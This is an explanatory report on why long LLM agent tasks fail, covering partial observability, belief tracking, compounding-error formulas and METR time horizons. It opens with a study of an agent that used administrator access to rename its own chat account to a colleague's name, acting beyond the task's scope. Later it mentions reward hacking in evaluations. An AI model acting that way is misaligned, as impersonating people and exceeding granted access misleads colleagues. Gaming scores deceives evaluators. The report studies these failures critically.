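# Partial observability, hidden state and compounding errors in long LLM agent tasks

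## What does an agent see, remember and change during a long task?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, other software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. People use these agents to write programs, answer customers and update business records, and a single task may take hundreds of rounds. Long tasks are difficult partly because the agent sees only some of its environment, which researchers call partial observability. The outcome can depend on facts the agent has never read, which make up the hidden state. Errors also compound, because each choice is based on a growing record of earlier choices, so an early mistake can spoil much of the later work.

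*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in an imaginary software firm. The firm uses real open-source programs, with GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project plans and RocketChat for messages. Language models play the colleagues, each from a profile that gives a name, role and responsibilities. In one task, the agent has to ask a colleague called Alex Turner by chat where a code repository is, then clone (copy) it and start a server.

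*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of 95 failed runs of other systems, traces one agent's attempt at this task. The agent had an administrator's login to the chat and used it to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, with nothing cloned and the account still named "Alex Turner".

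Xu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same incident, but in their version the agent could not find the right person to ask and renamed another user as a shortcut around the hard part of the task. Wang and colleagues worked from the released log of 201 events and give more detail, so their version is probably safer to follow. They also interpret the incident differently. They find no familiar model error in any single step and attribute the damage to the way the steps connect: the agent acted outside the task's scope, messaged the wrong person, believed the message had arrived, and never stopped to check.

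### The parts of an agent

In this report, an *agent* is a model together with its *harness*, the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores its memory and handles retries. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, uses the word more narrowly to mean the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate. The wider sense is more useful for studying failures, since nobody deploys a model without a harness. A *step* is one action together with the result the agent receives, and a *run*, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one complete attempt at a task.

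At each step the harness gives the model a *context*, which is all the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. In the main agent that Xu and colleagues tested, the context holds the history of the run so far and the latest observation, and the model replies with a terminal command, some Python code or a browser action. In the Alex Turner run, the agent took 98 actions and started waiting after roughly the first 17. If the harness kept the whole history, then by the sixtieth turn most of the turns in the context were the model's reports that it was waiting.

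*Stored memory* is information that the harness keeps outside the context and reads back later, such as notes, summaries or a database. It can preserve mistakes as well as facts. If the agent had saved a note that Alex Turner had the question, a later session would have started from that note with no sign that it was wrong.

### The environment as a formal model

The standard description of an agent that cannot see everything comes from work on planning under uncertainty. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in an office building. Its wheels slip, and its sensors sometimes show a corridor as a corner. If the robot responded only to its latest reading, it would do the same thing in every spot that looked alike, so it has to remember some of what it has done and seen. The paper models this problem as a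 partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has six parts.

| Part | Formal meaning | In the Alex Turner task |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The possible conditions of the environment | Every account, message, file and running program in the firm, and whatever governs how each colleague will reply |
| Actions, A | What the agent can do | A command, a click, a chat message |
| Transition rule, T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ | Saving the new name changes the user directory; sending the question puts it in one person's inbox |
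| Observations, Ω | What the agent can receive | The text of a web page, the output of a command, an error message |
| Observation rule, O(s′, a, o) | The probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′ | The chat page displays the open conversation and not what other people are reading |
| Reward, R(s, a) | The expected immediate payoff of action a in state s | Credit for a cloned repository and a running server |

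At each step, the environment is in state sₜ and the agent takes action aₜ. The environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ according to T, and the agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁ according to O. The agent never receives the state itself, so it has to choose its action based on its history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ). Its policy π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the probability of each action after that history. For an LLM agent, the context is the history, or whatever the harness has kept of it.

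A task is partially observable when different states are consistent with the same history. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web agent that sees only the tab in focus, or only the part of a page that fits on the screen. They contrast this with a text game that prints its complete position at every move, so the latest observation is the state and the player needs no memory. Ideally, an agent that can't see the full state holds a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it as observations arrive.

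The agent cannot tell from a silent chat window whether Alex has the question and is busy or somebody else has the question. But missing information was only part of the problem in the Alex Turner run. According to Wang and colleagues, two of the observations the agent received showed evidence of its mistake, and it acted on neither. An agent can end up in the same long wait because it never received a fact or because it received the fact and didn't use it, and these problems need different remedies.

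The model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, which Kaelbling and colleagues regard as one of its strengths. A robot loses time when it stops to ask the way, and it learns that a corridor is a dead end when it drives into the wall. In an office, the question to "Alex" also put a message in front of the wrong person. That effect is easy to miss because asking a question doesn't feel like changing anything.

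The "Markov" in the formalism's name refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Adding more information to the state can usually make this true. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a test of agents on customer records, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) include in the state the customer database, the customer's private instruction, the conversation so far, and the internal condition of the software that simulates the customer and runs the tools. Outside a test, such as in a real office, nobody can list the full state, and Wang and colleagues allow for environments whose rules change over time or depend on more than the present state.

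The solution methods of Kaelbling and colleagues also need a list of every state, which they acknowledge is a weakness. The state of a company's digital workspace may include the contents of millions of files, along with service settings and system logs. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* that this is too much to fit in a model's context. Access rules would also prevent the agent from reading some of it. Researchers working on LLM agents therefore rarely solve the POMDP, and mostly use it to specify what the agent can't see.

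### What ordinary tool use conceals

The most familiar gap in what an agent can see is other people's intentions. In *τ-bench* (2024), agents serve simulated shop and airline customers. Each customer follows a written instruction, hidden from the agent, that sets out who they are, what they want and what they would settle for. The customer cannot see the agent's exchanges with its tools, so either side can be wrong about what the other knows.

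The agent also doesn't see records it hasn't opened. In *τ-bench*, it can read the databases only through tool calls, each of which returns a small piece. An agent that never looks up an order doesn't learn that the order has already shipped, and its context may contain nothing to suggest looking.

A call can also have effects that do not appear in its reply. *World of Workflows* (2026) gives an example from the business platform ServiceNow, set up with 55 active workflows and about 4,800 business rules. When someone assigns a piece of equipment to a user who then holds more than three items, one workflow lowers the user's security clearance by one level. That drop triggers a second workflow, which removes any item that now requires a higher clearance than the user has. If an agent has two items to assign to the same person, the first assignment can be valid and succeed but still lower the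 person's clearance, and equipment may disappear from their account while the agent prepares the second call. An agent that checks only the reply to each call would not notice these changes.

Tools are also partly hidden from the agent. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model of tool-calling agents in which the hidden state includes the code behind every tool and the current health of every service. The agent sees the tools' names and descriptions and whatever they return. This matters most when a tool returns nothing. Wang and colleagues note that a missing response is not evidence of failure. A payment service, for example, may complete a payment and then lose the connection before confirming it, and an agent that tries again may pay twice.

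Agents also usually can't see the reward while they work. Banerjee and colleagues withhold the success criteria and give no score until the interaction ends. Office work is often similar, because the person who set the task has a standard in mind that the agent learns only when that person returns the work.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

People use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably, which Chen and colleagues argue causes confusion. A long-horizon task takes many decisions to finish. A long-context model can take in a large amount of text at once. The whole system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

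Long context, long-term memory and long tasks can each occur without the others. A harness can take an agent with a short context through a task of many steps by summarising or discarding old material, though it may lose a detail that matters later. A model that can read many books at once may start every session with no memory of earlier ones. An assistant that remembers a customer's seat preference from one month to the next has long-term memory, but it may never do anything that takes more than three steps. So a larger context window does not by itself give an agent long-term memory, and a good score on a memory test does not prove that the agent can finish a long task.

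### How long is a long task?

The Alex Turner run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and it made two changes outside the agent: a renamed account and a misdirected message. Wang and colleagues think these changes are what matters. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would not have restored the account's name. They conclude that no single count defines a long task, and call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. Chen and colleagues define length as the number of decisions a task requires. Their definition is easier to apply, but it gives a routine chore of fifty independent clicks the same length as a fifty-step repair whose steps depend on one another.

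Another drawback of step counts is that they depend on the harness as well as the task. Xu and colleagues count each call to the language model as one step, and their agent can use a call for a single click or for a program that edits a hundred files. Step counts also depend on the agent's mistakes, so a long log is often a sign of errors rather than of a difficult task. Wang and colleagues give an example in which repeated failures turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, and they therefore separate the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises. In the Alex Turner run, most of the 98 actions were waiting.

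Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write. A token count can mean the length of the record or the total amount of text the model has processed. Suppose every step adds 500 tokens to the history and the harness sends the whole history back each time. After 98 steps the record is 49,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 98), or about 2.4 million. The length of the record determines whether it fits in the context, while the total processed largely determines the bill. Neither is a good measure of how hard the decisions were. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

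Clock time measures something different again, because it includes delays from servers, models and colleagues. It is useful for setting limits. Banerjee et al., for example, stop a trial after 1,200 seconds or 30 turns of conversation, whichever comes first.

Human time avoids several of these problems because it is based on how long people take to do the task, not on the agent's run. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, uses it to define an agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that the figure refers to the amount of serial human labour the agent can replace. The agent may need far more or far less time, so a time horizon of two hours does not mean that it can work alone for two hours, though readers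 often take it that way.

Human completion time is also an imperfect measure of task length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers generally give people the same instructions and tools as the agents, ask them to work quickly, and take the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. When reliable times aren't available, they use expert estimates or times from quality checks. The results probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the participants know much less about the surrounding project than someone who does that work every day.

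### Able to succeed, and reliable

Wang and colleagues separate several outcomes that bear on whether an agent has managed a task of a given length. A run completes the task if the goal holds at the end. It completes the task within policy if, in addition, the agent had authority to take every action and broke nothing that had to stay intact. A run can also end safely without completing the task, if the agent stops or hands over to a person where the rules allow this. If the renamed account had produced the repository's location and the server had started, the run would have completed the task, but not within policy, because the task gave the agent no authority to edit the user directory.

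The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, because the model samples its words at random, colleagues answer differently, and some of the hidden state will have changed. One success shows that the agent can do the task, while *reliability* is how consistently it succeeds. An agent with a 70 percent chance of success on each of five independent runs is nearly certain to succeed at least once (99.8 percent), but its chance of succeeding all five times, which researchers write as pass^5, is about 17 percent. Reliability also includes succeeding under changed conditions, such as a reworded request, a slower server or a colleague who gives vague answers. Five successes in identical copies of the same office are weak evidence that the agent can handle such changes.

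## How fast does success fall as the number of steps grows?

The multiplication behind pass^5 also applies to the steps within a single run. Suppose each step goes right with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, and one wrong step makes the task fail. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. At a step accuracy of 99 percent, a task of 10 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, a task of 100 steps 37 percent, and a task of 500 steps less than 1 percent.

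Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define step accuracy as the share of cases in which the model gets from one step to the next correctly, even if the starting state was already wrong. Otherwise, an early mistake would count against every later step, and the estimate of p would already include some of the compounding that the formula is meant to model.

The formula also gives the length of task an agent can manage at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

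n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table shows the result for four step accuracies, rounded down to whole steps.

| Step accuracy, p | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 6 steps | 2 steps | none |
| 0.99 | 37% | 68 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 90% | 692 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

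When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is approximately −e, so the task length at 50 percent success is roughly 0.69/e. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent manage tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks it can manage. An agent that can complete 692 steps with 50 percent success can complete only ten with 99 percent success.

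### Bad news or good news?

Pessimists point to how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will probably fail a 100-step task.

Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Improving step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent raises a single-step score by less than one point, yet it extends the 50 percent length from 68 steps to 692. If that length started at one step and doubled every year, the step accuracies required in successive years would be 50, 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98 percent. A chart of those scores would appear to level off, although by the last year the agent could handle tasks 32 times as long as in the first. Tests made of short questions can therefore suggest that progress is slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially, which is the illusion that the paper's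 title refers to.

Both sides agree that halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Whether that is encouraging depends on how hard it is to keep halving the error rate, which can't be calculated from the formula.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known pessimist is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he set out the argument in 2023. He applied it to tokens rather than an agent's steps. A language model is *autoregressive*, meaning it writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far. If each token has an independent chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed", and the news site PPC Land reported that he repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

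If a model makes one error per thousand tokens, the formula gives it a 0.7 percent chance of writing 5,000 tokens without an error. Models now write correct programs longer than that, so either their error rate per token is much lower or the formula describes them badly.

LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes a 2024 interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether a model's training might bring it back towards the truth after an error. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford computer science site, accepts the algebra and discusses whether it fits systems in which a verifier checks the model's work. If a formula that allows for recovery from errors fits such systems better, LeCun's algebra is still correct but describes a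 different kind of system.

A different objection is that errors do not spread evenly over a text. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens are "key", meaning that they really depend on material far back in the context, and that most of the rest become nearly certain once the model has enough text to go on. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct answer becomes

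(1 − e₁)^k × (1 − e₂)^(n − k)

where e₁ is the error rate on key tokens and e₂ is the much lower rate on the others. They add that k grows more slowly than n.

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens makes long texts more likely to be error-free only if key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. Suppose a model makes ten errors on average in 1,000 tokens. If every token is equally risky, the chance of no errors is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. If all the risk falls on 50 key tokens, each with a 20 percent error rate, the chance is 0.8^50, or about 0.001 percent, which is slightly worse.

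This may well be true of a long essay, where much of the text follows from what came before, but it is less convincing for an agent that has to make a new decision at every screen. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that long tasks remain hard when the number of hard decisions grows with the length of the task.

### What repair changes

People who do long tasks make mistakes all the time and fix most of them. Suppose the agent or its harness catches a fraction r of errors and undoes them completely before they cause damage. The error rate that remains is e(1 − r), so the chance of completing n steps is

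(1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that makes errors on 1 percent of steps completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time if it repairs none of them, 61 percent if it repairs half, and 90 percent if it repairs nine in ten. An agent with 99.9 percent step accuracy and no repair would also succeed about 90 percent of the time. A developer who cannot make the model more accurate may therefore get the same result from better checking. Having several copies of a model vote on each step can also lower the remaining error.

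Repairing a constant share of errors slows the decline, but success still falls exponentially with the number of steps. If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps and repairs nine in ten errors, it completes a 1,000-step task 37 percent of the time, about as often as it would complete a 100-step task without repair. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, the agent has to cut its rate of unrepaired errors to a tenth, by making fewer errors, repairing more of them, or both.

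The formula also overstates the benefit of repair because it assumes that checking never does harm. A checker can reject correct work, and the agent may then replace it with something wrong. If this happens to a fraction f of the correct steps, the error rate per step becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f. In the example where nine in ten errors are repaired, an f of 0.5 percent lowers success from 90 percent to 55 percent.

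Some errors cannot be undone. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" could have changed the name back, but once the wrong colleague had read its message, it couldn't have reversed that. r can be high only if the agent notices its mistakes while they are still reversible.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, which measures task length in human working time, can be used to test these formulas on real agents. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task and reviews the results for *reward hacks*, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work as intended.

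The next stage is to fit a curve relating success to human time. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 1 to near 0, with time on a logarithmic scale. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals T₅₀, the formula gives one half. The 80 percent horizon, T₈₀, is the time at which predicted success is 0.8, and it equals T₅₀ / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

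OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's 80 percent figure for the same model as 25 minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate of the 50 percent horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks.

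Cotra does not take the figure of 12 hours literally, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and most of their human completion times are estimated rather than measured. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

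The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The time the horizon takes to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. So METR's figures are better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of the exact length of task a given agent can do.

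### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that one number might be enough to describe an agent's decline. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The *hazard* is the probability of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. If an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human working time, its success falls in the way that a radioactive material decays:

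P(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

The 50 percent horizon is then the agent's half-life. The formula is again p^n, with n counting human minutes instead of steps. Dividing the task differently doesn't change its chance of success as long as every piece has to succeed, so an hour's work is as likely to succeed in one piece as in six pieces of ten minutes.

Ord's proposal explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not manage two. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

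The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The horizon at success rate s is ln(s)/ln(0.5) times the 50 percent horizon. That is about a third of the 50 percent horizon for 80 percent success, a seventh for 90 percent, and a seventieth for 99 percent. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would therefore succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes or less. When Ord was writing, METR's 50 percent horizon was doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, agents would reach any given task length at 80 percent success about a year after reaching it at 50 percent, and at 99 percent success about four years after.

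Ord drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord favours the exponential for having one adjustable parameter, while METR's curve has two. The paper includes no formal statistical comparison, and Ord calls the results merely suggestive.

People fit the pattern less well. Their success rate in METR's data was about 50 percent at an hour and a half, which would imply about 6 percent at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20 percent. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. The gap could also come from averaging, since the human curve combines people of different ability, and the stronger ones account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

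### Is the 80 percent horizon a third of the 50 percent horizon?

The 80 percent prediction is easy to check where METR has measured both horizons. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are in Ord's paper, and those for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 are in tdo's post.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
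| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |

Ord considered the first result close enough, given the noise in the data. But all three measured horizons are shorter than predicted, and for GPT-5 the gap is large. Three agents from 2025 are a small sample, and the estimates for later agents may be too imprecise to help. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval on the 50 percent horizon gives a predicted 80 percent horizon anywhere from 1.7 to 21 hours.

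The measured ratios are probably also less exact than they look. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for an AI system than one that takes five. All three measured 80 percent horizons lie in this range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

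Still, there is good reason to expect ratios below a third, because some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others, as Ord partly anticipated. The agent fails most of the risky tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80 percent horizon, while the safer ones keep the average success rate up on longer tasks. Averaging over tasks with different half-lives always gives a ratio below 0.32. A hazard that changes during a run could also produce such a ratio.

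METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all of these tasks shared a half-life of 137 minutes, its chance of success on each would be between 40 and 63 percent. Over six runs, it should then succeed every time on no more than about 7 percent of the tasks and fail every time on no more than about 5 percent. A 50 percent horizon is therefore a poor guide to the odds on a particular task. Ord's example of Monday and Tuesday also needs care, because an agent that gets through Monday may be good at that kind of work, and its chance on a similar Tuesday would then be much better than even.

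The 99 percent horizon is a prediction, not a measurement. For GPT-5, the half-life gives a 99 percent horizon of about two minutes, while a logistic curve drawn through the model's two measured horizons gives about 29 seconds. The two curves agree at 50 percent by construction but differ by a factor of four at 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. It would need many more tasks to measure one, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

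### The assumptions behind p^n

The simple formula assumes that every step is equally hard, errors are independent, the agent repairs none of them, and the task succeeds only if every step does. A separate formula above accounts for repair, but the answer can also change considerably if any of the other three assumptions is false.

Steps are rarely equally hard. For example, a task might have 99 routine steps at 99.9 percent accuracy and one difficult decision that the agent gets right half the time. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.999^99 × 0.5, or about 45 percent. The average step accuracy is 99.4 percent, for which p^n gives 55 percent, which is too high. Length also matters much less here than the formula implies. Doubling the number of routine steps lowers success only to 41 percent, whereas making the difficult decision reliable would raise it to about 90 percent.

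The formula p^n assumes that errors are independent, so it underestimates success when errors are concentrated in some runs. Suppose an agent understands the instructions on half of its runs and makes no mistakes, but misunderstands them on the other half and gets 98 percent of steps right. Its average step accuracy is 99 percent, so p^n predicts 37 percent success on a task of 100 steps. The true figure is 57 percent, because the errors fall on runs that were likely to fail anyway. Dependence between errors can also lower success. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains some (self-conditioning), so accuracy measured on the first few steps of a task can overestimate accuracy on later steps.

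Whether every step has to succeed depends on the task and on how people judge it. METR, for example, counts 1,000 separate maths problems that each take a person an hour as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could work on them at once. An agent that solves 99 percent of such problems will get about 990 right, which most people would call a good result, although its chance of getting all 1,000 right is about 0.004 percent. If the 1,000 problems were successive steps of one proof, the ten mistakes could make the whole proof worthless.

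## What goes wrong when the agent cannot see the whole environment?

The formulas for compounding error take the chance of a wrong step as given. Agents often take a wrong step because the right action depends on a fact they have not seen. The agent can then act on a guess or use a step to find out. For small problems, the theory of planning under uncertainty gives an exact rule for choosing between the two.

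### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a game. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one of them. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. The tiger's position is the hidden state, and the agent starts out believing the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door.

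After each step, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule in two stages. It first allows for any change its own action made to the environment, and then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. With T for the transition rule and O for the observation rule, as in the formal model of partial observability, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o)

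Here b is the old belief, and the sum runs over every state s the environment may have been in. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The first stage is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) say in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left it out, which gives a wrong belief whenever an action changes the state.

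Listening does not move the tiger, so only the second stage matters until the agent opens a door. If the first report puts the tiger on the left, the probability that it is there rises to

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second matching report raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, while a contradictory one returns it to one half. The belief therefore depends only on the lead, the number of reports for one door minus the number for the other. Six reports for the left and four for the right justify the same belief as two for the left and none for the right.

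The table gives the average result of opening the favoured door at each lead. The last two columns describe an agent that listens until it reaches that lead and then opens the favoured door.

| Lead | Chance the door is safe | Average payoff of opening | Average number of reports needed | Average payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
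| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

An agent that is 85 percent sure a door is safe should not open it, because finding the tiger loses ten times as many points as the safe door earns. Opening the door breaks even at 10/11, or about 91 percent certainty. Among rules that wait until reports for one side outnumber those for the other by a fixed number, a lead of three is best and earns about 5 points on average. Opening a door at once loses 45 on average, so listening first improves the result by about 50 points. Waiting for a lead of four makes the agent slightly safer, but the extra reports lose more points than the added safety gains.

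Looking before acting therefore has a calculable value. A check is worth making when the expected benefit of the decisions it would change outweighs the time and effort it takes. The designer of the Tiger problem supplies all the numbers for this calculation, but an agent working in an office has to estimate how reliable its information is and how much harm a mistake would do, and it may not realise there is anything to check.

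### Why exact solutions stop working

The Tiger problem has two states, but an environment described by n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ, and an exact belief assigns a probability to each. Six facts give 64 states, and 60 give more than a billion billion. A business database holds far more than 60 facts, not counting others such as whether the system is live or a test copy.

Choosing the best action is even harder, because a complete plan must include an action for every possible sequence of observations. In the Tiger problem, a two-turn plan consists of a first action and a second action for each of the two possible observations. Each of these three decisions has three options, so there are 27 possible plans. A four-turn plan has 15 decisions, which gives about 14 million plans, and a five-turn plan has 31, which gives about 600 trillion.

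Good planning programs rule out most of these plans without examining each one, but exact planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With no limit on the number of steps, exact planning is undecidable, so no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

Approximate planners can handle larger problems. They may track a few hundred sampled states instead of all of them, and simulate thousands of possible continuations before each action. But they still need the transition and observation rules, or a simulator that approximates them, and nobody has written these rules down for a real office.

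### What a language model does at the two doors

Most LLM agents keep no explicit belief about the hidden state and choose each action from the record in their context. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that this makes agents inconsistent, because two records can justify the same belief and still lead the model to act differently. For example, ten reports that favor one answer six to four can justify the same belief as two reports that agree on it, since the lead is two in both cases, but the text in the context is very different.

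Their proposed remedy, the Belief-State Engine, is a program outside the model that does the Bayesian arithmetic. At each step it shows the model the current probabilities but not the record. They tested it on the Tiger problem with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, against two other GPT-4o agents. One saw only the latest report, and the other kept a summary of its belief in its own words. Each agent played the same 40 games.

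Both of the other agents opened a door on the first turn of every game, relying on a single report that was 85 percent accurate, and each won 32 games. Writing its belief down in words made no difference to how the second agent played. The agent that saw exact probabilities listened 1.45 more times on average and won 38 games. A player that starts with one report and listens until one door has two more reports than the other would listen about 1.7 more times and win 97 percent of its games. The model's play was therefore close to a sensible rule, although nobody had told it when to open a door.

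When Chattopadhayay and Halder switched off the part of the program that takes in observations, the displayed belief stayed at 50 percent, and the model kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games. The model was evidently responding to the displayed number. The other two agents failed to produce such a number or to identify the need for one.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. A separate run of the same set-up won only 21 of 25 games (84 percent), roughly what a player would achieve by opening after one report. On a second task, attacking a network of six machines that may or may not be vulnerable, the three agents' average scores were too close to separate, and the agent with the written summary scored highest. Chattopadhayay and Halder also ran only two of the six comparison agents they had planned, leaving out agents that reason step by step and agents that keep a full log,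 which are the most common kinds. So the experiment shows that GPT-4o could act on a correct probability, but not that an ordinary agent with a full record would do worse.

The method also needs a complete model of the environment. Without one, an agent can keep a simpler account of what it believes. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) replaces the raw record with a knowledge graph, a set of short statements about, for example, which object is in which room. The harness adds new statements and deletes outdated ones as observations arrive. The statements carry no probabilities, though some memory systems do store probabilities. If the agent's quick decisions keep failing a check, the harness copies the graph several times, has the model imagine a different continuation from each copy, and tends to drop the copies that make no progress. The copies then partly serve as a belief, since they represent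 several ways things could turn out.

### Plans built on guesses

An agent that lacks a fact can also assume it and carry on. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a more cautious one. The main test is a game in which an agent has to fetch a coin in a building of nine rooms. The agent knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. A cautious agent plans only as far as the connections it has seen, looks around, and plans again. An assuming agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route, and replans when the game rejects a move.

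The two approaches solved almost the same share of the 100 problems. Averaged over three models, agents that wrote their own plans solved 98 to 100 percent of them at every route length. But the cautious agents had 0.02 to 0.07 failed attempts per problem, while the assuming agents had 1.9 to 4.2, with more on longer routes. A route that relies on several guesses fails if any one of them is wrong, so the probabilities of the guesses being right multiply, just as the success rates of steps do in a long task. Three independent guesses that are each 83 percent likely to be right are all right only 57 percent of the time.

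Agents that made assumptions reached the same accuracy because their mistakes had almost no consequences. When the game rejects a move, the agent stays where it is and learns that the connection is missing. It can then try again until it has used roughly one attempt for each hidden connection. An office agent that guesses wrong may send a message or change a record before anything rejects the action.

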